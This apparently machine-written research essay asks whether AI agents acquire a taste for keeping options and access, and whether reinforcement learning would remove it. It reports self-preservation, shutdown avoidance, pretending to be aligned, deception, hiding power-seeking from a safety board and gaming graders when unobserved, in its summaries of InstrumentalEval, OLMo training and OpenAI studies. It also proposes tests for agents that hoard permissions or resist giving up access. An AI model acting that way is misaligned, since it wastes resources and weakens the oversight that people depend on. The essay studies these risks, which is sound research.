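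Nearly all the models preferred one group of questions. The researchers had collected text that models produced when free to write anything, then written questions that would prompt similar text. Most of these questions invite reflection on abstract subjects. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure and argue that training did not aim to produce it. If so, models can acquire consistent preferences that their developers never rewarded directly, which makes an unplanned preference for options more plausible. But this preference may have a simpler explanation, since the questions were designed to prompt text that models already tend to produce. The researchers also had no versions of the models from before their later training, so they could not tell when the preferences arose.

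None of the tasks gave a model more choices or wider access than another, so the experiment does not test whether models like having options. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, cover the revealed preferences of Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 along five dimensions, including agency. A preference for agency is closer to a preference for options, but a model could prefer tasks with more agency because the work is more varied, not because it values the freedom. A test that separates these two explanations would have to vary the freedom while keeping the work the same.

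A model without a task does not need options to complete one. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each and told them they could do what they wanted. The agents had a memory that lasted through the ten cycles of a run, and could send messages to a human operator. Some gave themselves projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ants. Others ran experiments on their own behaviour or wrote philosophy about their own nature.

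No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue beyond the end of the session. The agents could easily have asked, since they sent the operator about 80 messages in total. We might expect an agent that wanted options for their own sake to ask for some. Szeider suggests that current models take the limits of their situation as given, and attributes the patterns mainly to the human text they learned from.

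A behavior that occurs in 15 percent of runs would have about one chance in twenty of never appearing in so few runs. Three runs per model reveal almost nothing about any single model. The agents saved a lot to memory, from about 6 entries per run for Grok 4 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.1, but the prompt had told them that they maintained a database of memories, and their projects needed one. Wang and colleagues gave their models free time with more powerful tools, including web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew fractals and other mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read news about astronomy.

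### Giving models the human choice task

None of these experiments measures the free-choice premium, because none lets a model decide between choosing for itself and having something else choose. The picture experiment would be easy to adapt. An agent could process a long series of files, and before each one decide whether to choose between two tools or have a program assign one. Practising with all the tools beforehand would show the agent that the assigned tool worked as often as the better of the two it could choose. The tools should really succeed or fail, so that the agent's choices affect its work.

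If the agent took the free route as often as people did, about 75 independent trials would normally be enough to distinguish its preference from an even split. Detecting a preference of only 55 percent would take nearly 800. The experimenters would then make the assigned tool more reliable in steps, as Munuera and colleagues did with their pictures, to find the point at which the agent stopped choosing for itself. Because the record of earlier trials stays in the agent's context, they could also see whether the preference faded as evidence built up that choosing for itself lowered its success rate.

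Tests on language models would need some controls that tests on people did not. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favour whichever option comes first or second, so the order of the routes should vary at random. The two routes should also require the same amount of writing, or an agent might avoid the route that offers a choice just because it takes more writing. The tools should have meaningless names so that familiar associations don't affect the result.

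A model trained as an assistant may also hand decisions to someone else because it has learned to defer to users, or make them itself because it has learned that users dislike being asked. To distinguish these habits from valuing choice, experimenters could vary whether the user, a program or another model assigns the tool. An agent that valued choosing should in all three cases prefer the route that lets it choose the tool, whereas deference should matter mainly when the user assigns it.

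Another task could test for the cautious form of option-seeking, in which an agent protects the options it has but doesn't look for more. The agent's last step in a job could be to remove its own access to a set of files. In a matched version, it would remove an unused account's access instead. Both steps would be equally easy, and the agent would know that no more work was coming. If it regularly completed the matched version but delayed or avoided removing its own access, it would be giving up success on the job to keep access it had no further use for.

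## What a taste for options would cost, and whether training would remove it

Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns more reward, so training should gradually remove an agent's habit of spending resources on options it cannot use. If this objection is right, the fourth premise of the argument from brains to AI systems fails. The objection's strength depends on whether the habit reduces the agent's reward, and by how much.

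### The cost of a small bonus

The following calculation uses invented costs for illustration and does not estimate them for any real system. Suppose an agent repeatedly decides whether to keep an option. The option's net cost is what the agent gives up to keep it minus what it is worth for the task, so an option worth keeping for the task has a negative net cost. Net costs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. An agent that cares only about the task keeps an option when its net cost is below 0, and an agent with an option bonus of w keeps it when its net cost is below w.

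The two agents act differently only when the net cost lies between 0 and w. This happens in a share w/2 of decisions, and the agent with the bonus then loses w/2 on average. Its average loss over all decisions is therefore

(w/2) × (w/2) = w²/4

Without a bonus, an agent gains an average of 0.25 per decision from the options it keeps, which gives a scale for the losses.

| Option bonus w | Decisions it changes | Average loss per decision | Share of the 0.25 gain lost |
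|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.0025 | 1% |
| 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.0042 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0625 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |

A small bonus does little harm because it changes only close decisions, where a mistake loses little. Doubling the bonus quadruples the loss, since the agent then makes twice as many mistakes and loses twice as much on each, on average.

The second row uses the human free-choice premium of about 0.13 rewards per trial. In this imaginary world, a person with that premium would lose less than 2 percent of what options are worth, which might be too little for learning or evolution to correct quickly. But the result depends on how often close decisions come up. If all net costs lay between 0 and 0.2, a person with the same bonus would lose 0.042 per decision, ten times as much. Training would therefore put more pressure on a small bonus if it often offered options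 with net costs slightly above zero.

### Bonuses that cancel out and bonuses that build up

So far the agent has received its bonus once per decision. It can lose far more by seeking options if it receives a bonus at every step, but it may lose nothing if it has to give the bonus back later.

Programmers met this problem when they added extra rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

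bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the number that makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ assigns a number to each situation. If Φ is higher where an agent has more options, the agent receives a bonus for gaining options and an offsetting penalty for losing them.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a spare tool raises Φ from 0 to 0.5. Picking up the tool gives the agent a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Putting it down on the next step gives a penalty of 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45 because it comes one step later, so it cancels the bonus exactly. If the agent holds the tool for longer, it loses 0.05 for each extra step, and the discounted total is still zero.

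*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the bonuses add up to the same amount over a whole task whatever the agent does, so they cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that this holds only if the potential is zero when the task ends. Otherwise, an agent could gain extra reward by finishing the task still holding the tool.

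Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with different value estimates. A taste for options that comes from this bonus is therefore the same as starting out too optimistic about them. Enough experience would correct the optimism, so the taste would not count as intrinsic option-seeking, but an agent that stopped learning early could keep it.

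An agent that earns a bonus for every step on which its options remain open has a very different incentive. With a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, never committing to anything is worth

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0

If the agent has to give up its options to finish a task, it will put the task off forever unless the reward for finishing is more than 1.0. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, the reward would have to be more than 10.

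Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, quotes researchers who got a similar result with a simulated cyclist. They rewarded the agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. Under a potential-based bonus, the agent would have lost on one half of the circle what it gained on the other.

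How much a taste for options hurts an agent's performance therefore depends on its form as well as its strength. A steady bonus for staying uncommitted would make an agent fail many tasks, so training on tasks that it must finish should strongly discourage that bonus. A small bonus for picking up a spare permission could persist because the same training might barely penalize it.

### When the reward counts the waste

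Training can remove only waste that lowers the reward, and how fast it does so depends on what else makes the reward vary. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large language model, gives a formula for this. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let g be how far the reward for those attempts lies above the reward for the others, in standard deviations. Under GRPO, the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π / (1 − π)), change at a rate proportional to

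g × π × (1 − π)

A behaviour becomes more common during training if its g is positive and less common if its g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was when reinforcement learning began. Reflection AI set the formula's one constant using a single training run, then used the formula to predict whether training would amplify or suppress various misbehaviours under different rewards. A related formula's predictions of the gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

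Suppose half of all attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, the rest receive 0, and asking for an unnecessary permission lowers the reward by 0.01. The standard deviation of the reward is about 0.5, so g is −0.01/0.5, or −0.02, and training discourages the request only a fiftieth as strongly as behaviour with a g of −1. Training also changes rare habits slowly. Language-model agents took useless shortcuts in 0.5 percent of attempts. For the same g, the log-odds of a habit that rare would fall about a fiftieth as fast as those of a habit that appears in half of attempts.

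A tiny loss of reward can matter much more when every attempt succeeds. If four attempts receive a reward of 1 and four receive 0.99 because they included the request, GRPO scores them +1 and −1, the same scores it would give four successes and four failures, because it measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. In practice, the effect is weaker because attempts also differ in length and other ways that affect the reward. If the request doesn't reduce the reward, all eight attempts score 0 and training doesn't discourage it.

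Developers often penalize waste. An agent that hits a time limit while collecting tools loses the whole reward, and penalties on length or computing reduce the reward with every extra step. Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for long answers because the model that scored the answers tended to score them higher, and it also penalized reasoning effort. Tasks can penalize a failure to commit, too. When Reflection AI trained its model on factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. A model that was 90 percent sure of its answer would therefore give up 0.4 on average by declining.

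Some tasks in the same training required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI added penalties for needless questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering, and the unnecessary questions became less common.

This gives the objection some support, because the habit declined once it reduced the reward. But it also shows that training can spread a useful behavior to situations where it is useless, and that the original reward did not correct this on its own. Needless questions are easy to notice in a conversation, but developers might not notice that an agent kept a few unnecessary permissions, and they would then have no reason to add a penalty.

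Many downsides of collecting options never affect the reward. In a simulated work environment, spare processors may be free, and a permission left open disappears when the developers delete the environment. If a coding task gives full marks whenever the tests pass, the agent scores the same whether it used one processor or ten. In real use, somebody pays for the processors, and an attacker might exploit the permission. An agent with an option bonus of 0.1 would not knowingly give up more than 0.1 of reward for an option, but the bonus does not limit the expense or harm the agent might cause other people.

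### Traits that the reward ignores

A taste that costs nothing may still become more or less common, because it can accompany something that the reward favours. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the model's answers, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and the trait

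where w is now not an option bonus but the factor by which training changes the probability of an answer. Suppose half of an agent's attempts include a request for extra access. If training makes those attempts 10 percent more likely and the others 10 percent less likely, the share rises from 50 to 55 percent. This could happen because the access helped, or because careful attempts succeed more often and also happen to include more requests.

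Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then tested the model with wrong suggestions. When the training suggestions had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the model ignored the wrong ones. When they had been right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three training runs at each level produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion.

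These models had learned to rely on suggestions, a useful means of reaching correct answers, instead of doing the arithmetic, although nobody rewarded agreement itself. Following a wrong suggestion earned no reward, but this happened too rarely to stop the habit in most runs. The third run at each level avoided the habit, so chance events in training also matter. Copies trained without suggestions answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, so the model could do the arithmetic itself.

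A preference unrelated to the reward can survive training, but it is harder to predict whether it will. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models a preference for cheese and another for America, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. After training that opposed neither preference, models still favoured cheese 90.0 to 99.7 percent of the time, but the American option only 18.8 to 89.0 percent.

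Studies of other training methods suggest that existing tendencies often survive later training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models about contested subjects such as immigration at many points in their training. The models' positions formed mostly while they were trained to imitate example answers. Later training on people's preferences rarely changed those positions much, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. The positions did change when the researchers used pairs of answers with clearly different values.

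Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a more general reason for persistence. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find one close to the model's existing behavior. If a model had picked up a taste for options from human writing, training on tasks where the taste made no difference would probably leave much of it intact.

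Researchers could check this directly by giving a model a preference for keeping spare permissions, as others have done with a preference for cheese. They could then train copies with different penalties for each unused permission and measure how large the penalty must be before the preference disappears. Testing the copies on unfamiliar kinds of access would show whether training had removed the preference or only taught the models not to keep the kind of permission it penalized.

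### Instrumental answers during one model's training

The most detailed evidence about how power-seeking changes during training comes from OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released copies saved at many stages. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 of these copies in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers to problems such as mathematics and coding.

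Each copy answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a test for signs that a model adopts intermediate goals nobody requested. The prompts test whether the model avoids shutdown, hacks computers, copies itself, hides unwanted behaviour, pretends to be aligned with people's wishes, or deceives. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it must say how it would respond, including any steps that people might not notice. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

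Instrumental responses rose and then fell:

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Preference training accounts for 10 of the 16 additional responses at the peak. The peak may be partly due to chance, since the copy of the model saved 25 steps earlier scored only 34.2 percent.

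The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the end of imitation and the end of training, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 began to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The rate of instrumental responses also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last copies.

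A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 68.75 percent of answers, but on only 55.3 percent at the peak and 88.2 percent at the end. At the start, at the end and at several points between, the agreement rate exactly equals the share of answers that GPT-4o did not flag, as it would if Gemini had flagged nothing. Gemini therefore seems to have found hardly any instrumental responses at any stage, and the rise and fall depend on GPT-4o's judgement alone. Alparslan and colleagues suggest a different reason for the higher agreement at the end, which is that the final answers were easier to classify.

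The results are also hard to apply to a taste for useless options. The prompts describe situations in which hidden influence or self-preservation would help, so the test has no control without an incentive. It records what a model writes about a situation, not what it does with real tools. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model learned to reason for longer, more answers might have hit the limit before reaching a plan, which could have lowered the rate even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

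Mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers may offer few chances to gain resources or avoid shutdown, so training on them would do little to reward power-seeking when it is useful or penalize it when it isn't. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this training narrows the range of answers a model gives, which would make unusual answers rarer. Turner's argument is about agents that regularly gain access and resources in order to finish their work, and training on that kind of work might have a different effect.

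### Different trends in other models

Other training has produced different trends. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which a model could hide power-seeking answers from a safety board. The model's rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change over reinforcement learning.

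The timing also varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The wider misbehaviour typically appeared late, after the model had learned at least three quarters of the task. The decline of an unwanted trait during one model's training therefore does not show that such traits generally fade with more training.

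A penalty for waste might also change what a model thinks its graders want without changing its taste for options. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. For one version, the documents described graders who rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite. For the other version, the two preferences were swapped. By comparing the versions, the researchers measured how far the model followed the graders, and they found that later copies did so more than early ones.

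If a model avoids useless permissions only because it expects a penalty, it may collect them when it believes it isn't being graded. To test for this with the same method, researchers could teach one version of a model that graders penalise unused permissions and another that graders ignore them, then give both a task in which extra permissions are useless. If only the second version collected them, the penalty would have suppressed the behaviour without removing the taste for options.
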